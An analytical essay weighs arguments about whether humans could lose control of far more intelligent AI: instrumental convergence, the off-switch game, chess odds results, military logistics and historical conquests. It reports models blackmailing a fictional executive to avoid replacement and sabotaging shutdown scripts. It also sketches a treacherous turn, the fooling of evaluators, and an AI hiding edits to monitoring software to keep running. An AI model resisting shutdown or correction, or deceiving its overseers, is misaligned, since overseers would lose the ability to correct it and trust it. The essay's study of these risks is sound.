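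I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, added the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought the result could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a single machine under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

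Good's best-known sentence, from 1965, describes the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the sentence usually omit this condition. Good was hopeful at the time. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which the writer James Barrat later reported, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

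Nick Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that a machine would be docile unless someone made it so. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine won't become kind just by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means, such as staying in operation, are useful for almost any goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named one human advantage, that "we get to make the first move". He also described the "treacherous turn". A machine with bad aims has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it, so good behaviour in testing may be weak evidence that its aims are good.

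In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued that the danger comes from engineers giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it find the best way to achieve it. If the objective is slightly wrong, a more capable machine will do more damage and be better at preventing people from interfering. Even a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off.

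Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. He said that copies of a digital mind can share whatever one of them learns, and that a system that can't act on the world directly may still manipulate people into acting for it. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports his example of a skilled manipulator who could invade a building in Washington without going near it.

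Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took this argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that developers grow an AI by training it rather than designing it piece by piece. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and nobody can tell which aims produced that behaviour. They argue that if a superintelligence has the wrong aims, there will be no second attempt.

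### The premises

These arguments fit a common structure:

1. **Gap.** AI will be far more intelligent than people.
2. **Power.** Far greater intelligence brings the power to prevail in a conflict.
3. **Conflict.** The AI's aims will conflict with human direction.
4. **Safeguards.** No safeguard that people set up beforehand will hold.
5. **Conclusion.** So people will lose control.

The popular short form of the argument, "the smarter party rules", goes straight from the premises about the intelligence gap and power to the conclusion. Hinton used it in an interview quoted in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023), where he said AI systems would be much more intelligent than people and then asked, "How do we survive that?" But an AI that could win any contest with people won't rule them if it never has a reason to start one or cannot get past the safeguards.

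Under the strict definition of control, people have lost control of an AI if it would win any conflict with them and nothing restrains it. Even if it obeys every order, they can correct it only while it is willing to accept correction. The argument needs the conflict premise only for the further conclusion that the AI will override people, but it needs the safeguards premise for both conclusions. Bales similarly distinguishes the capacity to dominate people from its active use, and treats active use as the part that needs more argument.

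The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on a longer version of the argument in 2021. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
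| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows into the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith also gave 95% to a last premise, that this loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, which barely changes the result. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Replacing both figures of 40% with 90% would raise the product to 27%. The 40% figures concern whether developers can give AI the right aims and whether people can contain a failure, and both questions are missing from the short form of the argument.

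People might also lose control without any conflict. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even a slow increase in AI ability could end human control "without any coordinated power-seeking", according to the abstract quoted in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. People would hand over one job after another to cheaper and better machines. The economy, the state and culture would then depend less on human participation and drift away from human interests, according to the summary in *Human empowerment in an AI society*. This argument does not rely on the conflict premise, so refuting that premise would not show that human control is secure.

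### Would an AI resist correction?

Suppose an airline asks an AI agent to cut its fuel costs. The agent can't cut them if someone shuts it down, and it will cut them less if someone changes its aim. More computing power, money and access to the airline's systems would all help. The same is true of an agent looking for a new medicine or calculating digits of π. An agent with almost any aim therefore has some reason to stay active, keep its aim and gain resources, even though nobody asked it to. This is called instrumental convergence. Hinton says an AI will realise that getting more control is "a very good subgoal".

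Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as Bales notes. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals that compete for rank, and that intelligence does not produce it. The Conscious Entities blog post *It's not Intelligence* similarly argues that a takeover requires "desires, plans, and intentions", which don't come automatically with computing speed or inventiveness.

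LeCun is right that a machine won't start to crave power just because it is clever. But an agent told to save fuel would still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't save fuel once it is off, and companies are building agents to pursue tasks. Bostrom and Russell had this motive for resisting people in mind, and LeCun's argument doesn't rule it out.

A more serious objection is that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help with many of the philosopher's own goals but would take too much time to earn. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a person who could use more money won't necessarily rob a bank, even if they were sure not to be caught, because most people also care about others and about the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026)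 argues that evolved minds have no single overriding goal, and predicts that truly intelligent AI will be similarly flexible. These points make an all-out pursuit of power less likely, but they do less to rule out ordinary resistance, since people with many goals also try to avoid being fired.

Gallow tested the thesis formally by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, or a series of choices, Gallow found that Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or allow more choices later.

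The bias towards preserving desires arises because keeping them leaves more possible results. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose A or B, or accept new desires that will make it choose A. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. If how much Sia likes each result is drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be its favourite. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so the probability that it keeps them is two thirds.

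Similar counting produces the bias towards later choices, but Gallow shows this is not a bias towards survival. For example, Sia could take a safe exit, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if Sia survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a random Sia will tend to play. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology, and concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence leads to catastrophe.

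However, the bias that survives Gallow's test matters most for control, because correcting an AI often means changing its goals, and a random Sia would tend to avoid that. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent that drops a goal isn't being irrational, because once it no longer has the goal, it isn't neglecting it. This seems correct about an agent that changes its own mind. But if engineers plan to change an agent's goal tomorrow, the agent still has the old goal today, and stopping them would serve that goal.

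Gallow's assumption of random desires is also questionable, as Gallow acknowledges, because developers don't choose an AI's aims at random. Thorstad raises the same objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), the best-known attempt to prove that AI will seek power. The theorem shows that under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the best policy keeps options open. Shutdown is a single state with nothing after it. If there is one shutdown state and four others, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, the best policy avoids shutdown four times out of five.

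Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. With 100 such states and four others, the same reasoning implies that the AI will end up in Dreamland 100 times out of 104. If that prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI harmless. If it is wrong because a capable AI would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, the number of states is not a good guide to what an AI will want. Either way, we can infer little from the theorem about a system that developers have trained for particular work.

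In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis without relying on such counts. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If an agent always chooses the action with the best expected result by its own standards, no position is better for it than having absolute power, whatever those standards are, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

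An agent must still weigh the risk of failure. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued life under human direction at *u*. It does better by attempting a takeover if its chance of success is greater than *u*. An agent that is fairly content under human direction, with *u* at 0.9, needs a chance above 90%, while a dissatisfied one, with *u* at 0.3, needs only a chance above 30%. A larger intelligence gap may raise the chance of success, so the gap and power premises make the conflict premise more plausible. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power and seeking it has serious downsides.

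This reasoning fails if the agent dislikes taking power, because it would then value a successful takeover at less than 1. Tarsney leaves that possibility largely open. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends instrumental convergence, concedes that the size of the bias is an open question.

Thorstad argues that the conflict premise supports a prediction of existential catastrophe only if AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An argument about loss of control needs a weaker premise, because people lose control of a system if it successfully resists correction on a single important matter, even if it does not seek to rule anyone.

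Observations of real models are more useful here than theorems about random ones. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer in conversation is a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, several leading models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before doing it.

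Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models resist shutdown in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave thirteen models simple tasks and warned them that a script would shut them down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the script. Some still did so when explicitly told not to interfere, in one case 97% of the time. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording and position of the instruction, so a model's training and instructions matter more than any universal tendency. But the experiment shows that a system with no evolved drive to dominate can still resist shutdown to finish a trivial task.

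### Could a safeguard hold?

People build the AI they want to control, an advantage no army has had over its enemy. Developers choose what a model learns from and which behaviour they reward. They can run the same model through thousands of invented situations, examine its internal workings, limit its access to the outside world and delete it if they don't like the result. If they can make it docile in Good's sense, its intelligence will help them stay in control.

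The worry is that developers can train behaviour but can't be sure which aims they have produced. Thorstad reviews two ways training can go wrong. First, developers can reward the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, an agent can learn an aim that fits the training but not the world outside it. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

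Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. A language model trained on nearly all of human knowledge can explain why collecting useless keys is a mistake, and wide experience should leave fewer situations in which its aims go wrong. This is a good reason to expect fewer absurd misunderstandings, but it doesn't show that a model that understands what people want will pursue it. A swindler has to understand well what the victim wants, and training that rewards whatever evaluators approve of can reward fooling them.

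Testing can only partly reduce the uncertainty. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures a day for a system that makes a million decisions a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The most important test would be a real opportunity to escape human control, but developers can't safely offer one. They can stage a fake opportunity, but a sufficiently intelligent system may recognise it. Tarsney concludes that nobody should be extremely confident before deployment that training has removed a dangerous tendency.

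Russell's proposed safeguard is to make the machine unsure of what people want, so that it has a reason to let them stop it. He and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, with two colleagues, analysed the idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). As a simplified example, suppose an AI has a plan that will be worth +10 to people with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. Going ahead without asking is worth 20*p* − 10 on average. If the AI first lets a person approve or stop the plan, and this person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the result is worth 10(*p* − *e*) on average. Asking is better than going ahead if

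e < 1 − p

The AI should defer to a person whose error rate is lower than the chance it gives of its own plan being wrong. For example, an AI that is 60% sure of its plan should defer to someone who is wrong 30% of the time, but if it were 99% sure, it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

A growing intelligence gap could therefore undermine this safeguard, because a more capable AI will often have less doubt and see more human mistakes. But it need not, because the doubt has to be about what people want, and people may remain the better judges of that even when the AI knows far more about everything else. The difficulty is keeping the AI from becoming confident about human wishes too early, or being confident and wrong.

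Yudkowsky and Soares think failure is close to certain because the aims people would be happy with are a tiny part of all possible aims. This argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments about shutdown. The number of bad aims matters only if training is about as likely to produce one aim as another, but developers train models specifically to be helpful and honest. However, the models in the shutdown and blackmail experiments had already been through such training.

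There is good evidence that no present method gives assurance about an AI's aims, but much less evidence that no method could. For the argument to work, the safeguards premise must be that every safeguard will fail, and a lack of assurance doesn't establish that. The lack of assurance may still be reason enough not to build the system. Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about".

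Good's condition also requires a machine to be docile before people can trust it to explain how to control it. They therefore need a way to make the first docile machine, or check that it is docile, without relying on what it tells them. They could use barriers that don't depend on its aims, such as restricted access, monitoring by other systems and human approval for risky actions. Whether those barriers hold depends on how much power greater intelligence gives the system behind them.

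## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

The power premise is that far greater intelligence lets a party prevail in a conflict. This is less obvious than it sounds, because an AI behind good barriers could be brilliant and still unable to change anything outside them. Ability is what a party could do if it had the means, such as design a drug or plan a military campaign. Power is having those means, which include money, machines, legal authority and people who carry out orders. A brilliant general without troops has ability but hardly any power. Advantage is specific to a particular conflict and also depends on where each side starts, so an army that would win in open country may lose in a mountain pass.

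Greater intelligence brings greater power only if it can outweigh a bad starting position, or if the more intelligent party can turn it into power before the other side reacts.

### Chess at odds

Chess players can measure how far skill makes up for having fewer resources by playing odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one of the usual pieces. Volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, that specialise in these games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs them on home computers and publishes the results.

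Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an unusually strict test in which 17 players, with an average rating of 2,166 (strong club level), each started a rook ahead of the chess program Leela. They played for prize money and had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 of the 31 games and lost five, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one computer.

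Leela can give the same odds to the world's best players in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players alive, lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. With only an extra knight, Nakamura had won one game in 16. Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 games against the same version, according to a forum post by lkaufman. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for beating a version that gives up its queen in return for a knight. At the slower of the two speeds allowed, only Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2,700 at blitz, finished ahead of it.

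| Leela gives up | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2,714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Nakamura | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Nakamura | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
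| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Xiong | Lost by 20 to 14 |

Kaufman estimates that in slow chess, a person rated about 2,600 is a fair match for Leela at knight odds, and a person rated about 2,400 is a fair match at rook odds. In blitz, the results at rook odds suggest a fair opponent rated about 2,900, which is above almost everyone. At queen odds, the fair opponent is close to an international master, at about 2,400. If Leela is rated 3,500 with all its pieces, a round figure for a top engine, then a lead of 1,100 points offsets a rook in slow chess or a queen in blitz, and a lead of 600 points offsets a rook in blitz. Comparing rook odds in slow chess and blitz suggests that time to think is worth about 500 points to a person who starts a rook ahead. This comparison doesn't depend on the 3,500 figure, which is uncertain.

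A perfect player would always win with an extra rook, so Leela depends on its opponents' mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping the position tense, even if that means giving away more pawns. In Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy score below 97% beat Leela at rook odds, and some players scored over 90% and lost. Long games also help the stronger side. The people who beat Leela at queen-for-knight odds needed more than 70 moves on average. A player with a 1% chance of a decisive mistake on each move has a 74% chance of avoiding one for 30 moves, but only a 49% chance of avoiding one for 70.

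If human control of AI depends on people making the right decision day after day, a more intelligent AI could exploit their mistakes. A barrier that needs no decisions, such as a computer with no network connection, gives it fewer chances to do so. Skill also has limits. A chess engine with only its king left cannot win, however well it plays, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

### What chess leaves out

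Chess has fixed rules, whereas in a real conflict either side can do something the other never considered. This probably favours the more inventive side, but people own the buildings and power supply that AI systems depend on, which could let them shut the systems down.

Both chess players also see the whole board, whereas an AI could prepare in secret and its overseers could watch it in ways it doesn't know about. Narayanan observes in the slides *AI as Normal Technology* that in most tasks, unlike in chess, chance or missing knowledge limits performance, as well as a lack of computation. If an election is a 60–40 contest given everything anyone could know beforehand, a perfect forecaster will pick the winner 60% of the time. A human expert who manages 58% is almost as good, and greater intelligence can't widen the gap.

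Chess players must play without help, and Kaufman would not have paid the prize to anyone suspected of using an engine. A player who started a rook ahead and could consult a top engine would win easily. People overseeing an AI may use other AI systems in the same way, although the AI can look for allies too.

Finally, a chess player must move or lose, but people can choose not to build an AI system, connect it to anything, or act on its advice. This option is the most valuable of the four to people and the easiest to give up, since a company that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't.

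### The case for separating capability from power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against the premise. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call "intelligence" a slippery concept and divide it into capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they disagree with people who fear superintelligence because those people assume that a more capable model will be more powerful, and so concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can intervene earlier, through institutions, incentives and regulation that determine how much power a capable system gets. They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

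*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between an increase in AI capability and its effects on society. A hospital, for example, must buy a system, test it, train its staff and change its procedures before the system can help or harm a patient. Somebody can stop the process at each stage.

The distinction is sound, and the short form of the control argument leaves it out. But the distinction doesn't settle whether people will use these opportunities to intervene. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that effects may well arrive gradually at first, and that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The chain is also shortest inside AI companies, which have the most capable models. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research within days, without involving a buyer or a regulator, long before any hospital uses it.

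Steven Pinker, a psychologist, had objected earlier that people imagine intelligence as a magic potion that can achieve any goal. In *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he describes intelligence as a collection of specialised devices, each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. This knowledge comes from proposing explanations and testing them against reality, so running an algorithm faster won't supply it. Pinker thinks even a power-hungry AI would be helpless without human cooperation.

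Some of Pinker's argument is now out of date. He described AI systems as idiot savants that could barely handle problems they were not set up for, and he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence. Several companies now pursue it openly, and a single model can write a program, plan an experiment and prove a theorem. Pinker's point about knowledge holds up better. He quotes Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a better chip to run on but must then wait for people to build a factory, import materials and connect the power.

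Waiting for experiments limits how much an AI gains by thinking faster. Suppose a project takes people ten months, six spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast still needs a little over four months, so it finishes only two and a half times as fast as people would. If it also chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many, it finishes in about two months. Better judgement can therefore reduce the delay further than speed alone, but some delay remains as long as the project needs any experiments. This objection has little force for work that needs no factory, such as breaking into a computer or finding a flaw in a proof.

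In a talk published on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski gives examples of greater intelligence failing to bring control. Stephen Hawking could study his cat's psychology for years and still not talk it into a carrier. Einstein was strong enough to use force, but then the contest would no longer be about intelligence, and the cat could do pretty well. Cegłowski also cites the Australian army's failed campaign against emus in the 1930s. Like Hawking, an AI on a server would have to achieve its goals by talking, and it might understand people as poorly as people understand cats.

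The example of Hawking and the cat counts against the idea that intelligence alone always wins, but it is less reassuring about who has power over whom. Most cats still end up at the vet, because their owners control the food and the doors and can try again the next day. People also understand bribes, threats and arguments, which makes them easier to influence than cats in one important way. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much more information about what moves people than Hawking had about what moves a cat.

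### Logistics and armies

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that machines better than the best humans are possible. Kaveh objects that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and a few vague paragraphs to the killing. In Kaveh's view, they treat the physical world like a game of chess, where we can be sure that the better player will win without knowing how. In the grim ending of *AI 2027*, an AI kills everyone in 2030, when people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh replies that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that a coordinated worldwide attack would need impossible logistics to escape detection.

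We can be confident that a chess engine will win without predicting its moves, but only if we know that it starts with enough pieces, which supports Kaveh on one point. But an argument that extinction by 2030 is unrealistic doesn't show that people will keep control until then or afterwards. An AI could resist correction without building any factories. Delay also protects people only if they notice the AI's preparations and respond.

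Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company, applies a similar objection to military power. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) considers whether an AI could defeat a state by seizing existing weapons, manufacturing its own, or getting leaders and soldiers not to fight. The US military has over two million troops, and people operate most of its equipment without an internet connection. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and vehicles, and thinks AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it even if they had controlled the whole internet and power grid. The military is also slow to replace such equipment, and the Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

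Steckler admits that no single obstacle is insurmountable and relies on their combined effect. If a takeover needs five steps and each has a 60% chance of success, the whole plan has about an 8% chance. The obstacles offer less protection if the AI can try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts would give about a 56% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts would not be independent, because people who discovered the first would prepare for the second. The level of protection therefore depends on whether people notice failed attempts, and they are much more likely to notice an attempt to seize an airbase than an attempt to guess a password.

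Old equipment protects well against an AI that wants to seize weapons, moderately well against one that has to build them, and hardly at all against one that persuades the people who give the orders.

### Hired hands, speed and access

Those who defend the premise reply that an AI doesn't need a body if it can get people to act for it. It could pay them, deceive them or advise them. On this view, Pinker's condition, "without the cooperation of humans", excludes the most likely case. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, most cooperation doesn't require that kind of persuasion. A courier who delivers a parcel for a fee acts in their own interest and may never learn who ordered it.

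Speed gives the AI more time to plan between human decisions. If overseers meet once a week and the AI thinks 50 times as fast as they do, it can do nearly a year of thinking between meetings. Having many copies is a more mixed advantage, because it helps most with attempts that leave no trace when they fail. Suppose copies of an AI try to recruit 1,000 employees, and each employee has a 0.5% chance of agreeing to help. The chance that at least one agrees is over 99%. But if each employee also has a 1% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reports it is less than 1 in 20,000.

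The strongest reply is that people will hand over power without being asked. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* compares an AI that gives excellent advice on running a factory with one that runs the factory, including logistics and the hiring and firing of workers. The second is more useful, so companies and armies have strong reasons to want it. Steckler quotes Ajeya Cotra describing rogue AI agents that gain control of an AI company's operations and its future systems. By then, governments and militaries might depend fully on those systems, which could let the agents seize "hard power". Steckler doubts that the military would ever hand over so much power.

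This reply is partly consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If people grant the access, the system's power comes from human decisions and not from intelligence as such, and different decisions could prevent it. Intelligence still matters, because people want to give a system more access the better it works, and because a clever system can make the next permission look harmless. But an organisation does not need to be as intelligent as a system to refuse to connect it to its payroll or weapons.

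### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes defeated far larger powers. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, collected three such cases for the research group AI Impacts in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He warns that he is not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital fell within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had some 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The Spaniards ambushed him, took a huge ransom in gold and executed him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around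 the Indian Ocean by 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannons.

Kokotajlo attributes these successes to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. The invaders had experience of arriving among strangers and exploiting their quarrels, and the people they attacked had no experience of such invaders. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies, and uses them in a larger fight. An AI would therefore not need to start out stronger than everyone else combined or invent a miraculous weapon.

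Historians dispute the claim that a tiny force toppled an empire. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, shows that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Oxford University Press (2021) likewise credits tens of thousands of Mesoamericans who served as warriors, guides and translators. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought in the final assault on the capital beside 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, who made up about 99% of the army.

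Cortés found a large army, chiefly from the city of Tlaxcala, that already wanted to fight the Aztecs. This supports Kokotajlo's account of how conquest works but weakens the comparison with AI, because an AI that needs human allies would have to find or create a faction with comparable strength and its own reasons to fight. Kokotajlo suggests that the conflict might be between people with AI advisers and people without them. Such factions exist, but the AI could not count on finding one.

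The other objection is that disease helped the conquerors. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox contributed as much to the fall of the Aztec capital as military resources and strategy did. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that it came after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fled the city, and that it played no part in Afonso's campaigns. But Afonso took ports and left the surrounding empires standing, so the case without disease is also the smallest conquest. The cases are better evidence that a small force can exploit a crisis than that it can succeed without one.

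A deeper problem is that the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. Their advantages were steel, horses and experience. Kokotajlo suggests that higher intelligence might do for an AI what experience did for the conquistadors. This is plausible, because a quick learner needs less experience, but the three cases can't test it. They show that a party with few resources can prevail over divided opponents if it has a moderate lead in the right skills, but not that greater intelligence is enough to give it that lead.

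### How large a lead, and in what

How large a lead in intelligence an AI would need to take control from humans depends on how much access it already has. An isolated system that can only send text to one trained reader has so few ways to act that even a huge lead might not help it. An agent that writes a company's code, manages its servers and can spend money starts with perhaps only a small disadvantage, so a moderate lead could be enough.

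*My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, measures a very large lead by whether an AI could advance technology by a century in one year if it had independent control of labs and factories. That condition matters as much as the speed, because the AI would have many untested designs if it lacked labs, and if it controlled them, somebody would already have given it power.

The lead also has to be in skills that matter for control, such as hacking and persuasion. A smaller lead is enough if the opponents are divided, in a hurry or dependent on the system, but it has to be larger if they share warnings and can switch to other tools.

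The size of the lead an AI needs also depends on what it is trying to do. Defeating every army would take an enormous lead or years of unnoticed preparation, and Kaveh and Steckler give good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. Resisting correction takes much less. An AI that maintains a company's monitoring software, and can hide one change from every reviewer, could keep running after its operators believed they had stopped it. It would need only to surpass those reviewers in one skill and to have access that the company had given it for ordinary work.

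## Comparisons with gorillas, ants, infants and states

Nobody has yet lived with an AI far more intelligent than people, so both sides of the argument about control look for evidence in other relationships between unequals. One side points out that gorillas depend on human decisions for their survival. The other replies that babies get what they need from much more intelligent mothers, and that voters remove governments that know far more than any voter. Some of these analogies are much stronger than others.

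### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy infers that because two things are alike in certain known ways, a further feature of one also belongs to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a weak example and a strong one. In the weak one, from 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. In the strong one, from 1934, a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a new compound had a chemical structure similar to morphine's and, like morphine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape. He correctly guessed that it would also relieve pain.

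Reid listed more similarities, but Schaumann had the better argument. A drug's structure helps determine what it does in the body, while having a moon has little to do with whether a planet supports life. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required the shared features to be causally connected to the inferred one in the familiar case. According to *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, Paul Bartha also thought most accounts paid too much attention to similarities between the two cases and too little to relations within each.

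Testing a comparison means asking what the two cases share, what someone infers from that, and whether the shared feature supports the inference. In these comparisons, the shared feature is usually a large gap in intelligence, and the inference is that the less intelligent side will lose control. The inference is justified only if the gap explains who prevailed in the familiar case. A difference between the cases matters if it could have changed the result.

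| Case | Who made whom | Do aims conflict? | Can they communicate? | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and humans | Neither made the other | Yes, mainly over land | Hardly | Humans |
| Ants and builders | Neither made the other | Only where people want to build | No | Builders, on that site |
| Baby and mother | The mother made the baby | Partly | In simple ways | The mother, who usually looks after the baby |
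| Domestic animals and owners | People bred the animals | Somewhat for pets, sharply for livestock | In simple ways | Owners |
| Natural selection and humans | Selection produced humans | Selection has no aims, but people limit their offspring | No | Humans, so far |
| Viruses and humans | Neither made the other | Viruses have no aims, but they cause disease | No | Humans over smallpox, neither over influenza |
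| Slaveholders and enslaved people | Neither made the other | Yes | Yes | Slaveholders, often for centuries |
| Citizens and states | Citizens made the state | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes one, sometimes the other |
| Humans and superhuman AI | Humans would make the AI | Disputed | Yes | Unknown |

### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once much more intelligent machines exist. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. In a passage from *Human Compatible*, quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that because humans are going to build machines with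 superhuman intelligence, they will have to retain power forever over things far more powerful than themselves.

Russell is right about the gorillas. The Sanger Institute's *What have we got in common with a Gorilla?* (2012) described them as severely threatened, with a few isolated populations and falling numbers. But people can also choose to protect gorillas. The mountain gorilla population of the Virunga range grew from about 250 around 1980 to just over 600 in a census finished in 2016, because people guard them from poachers.

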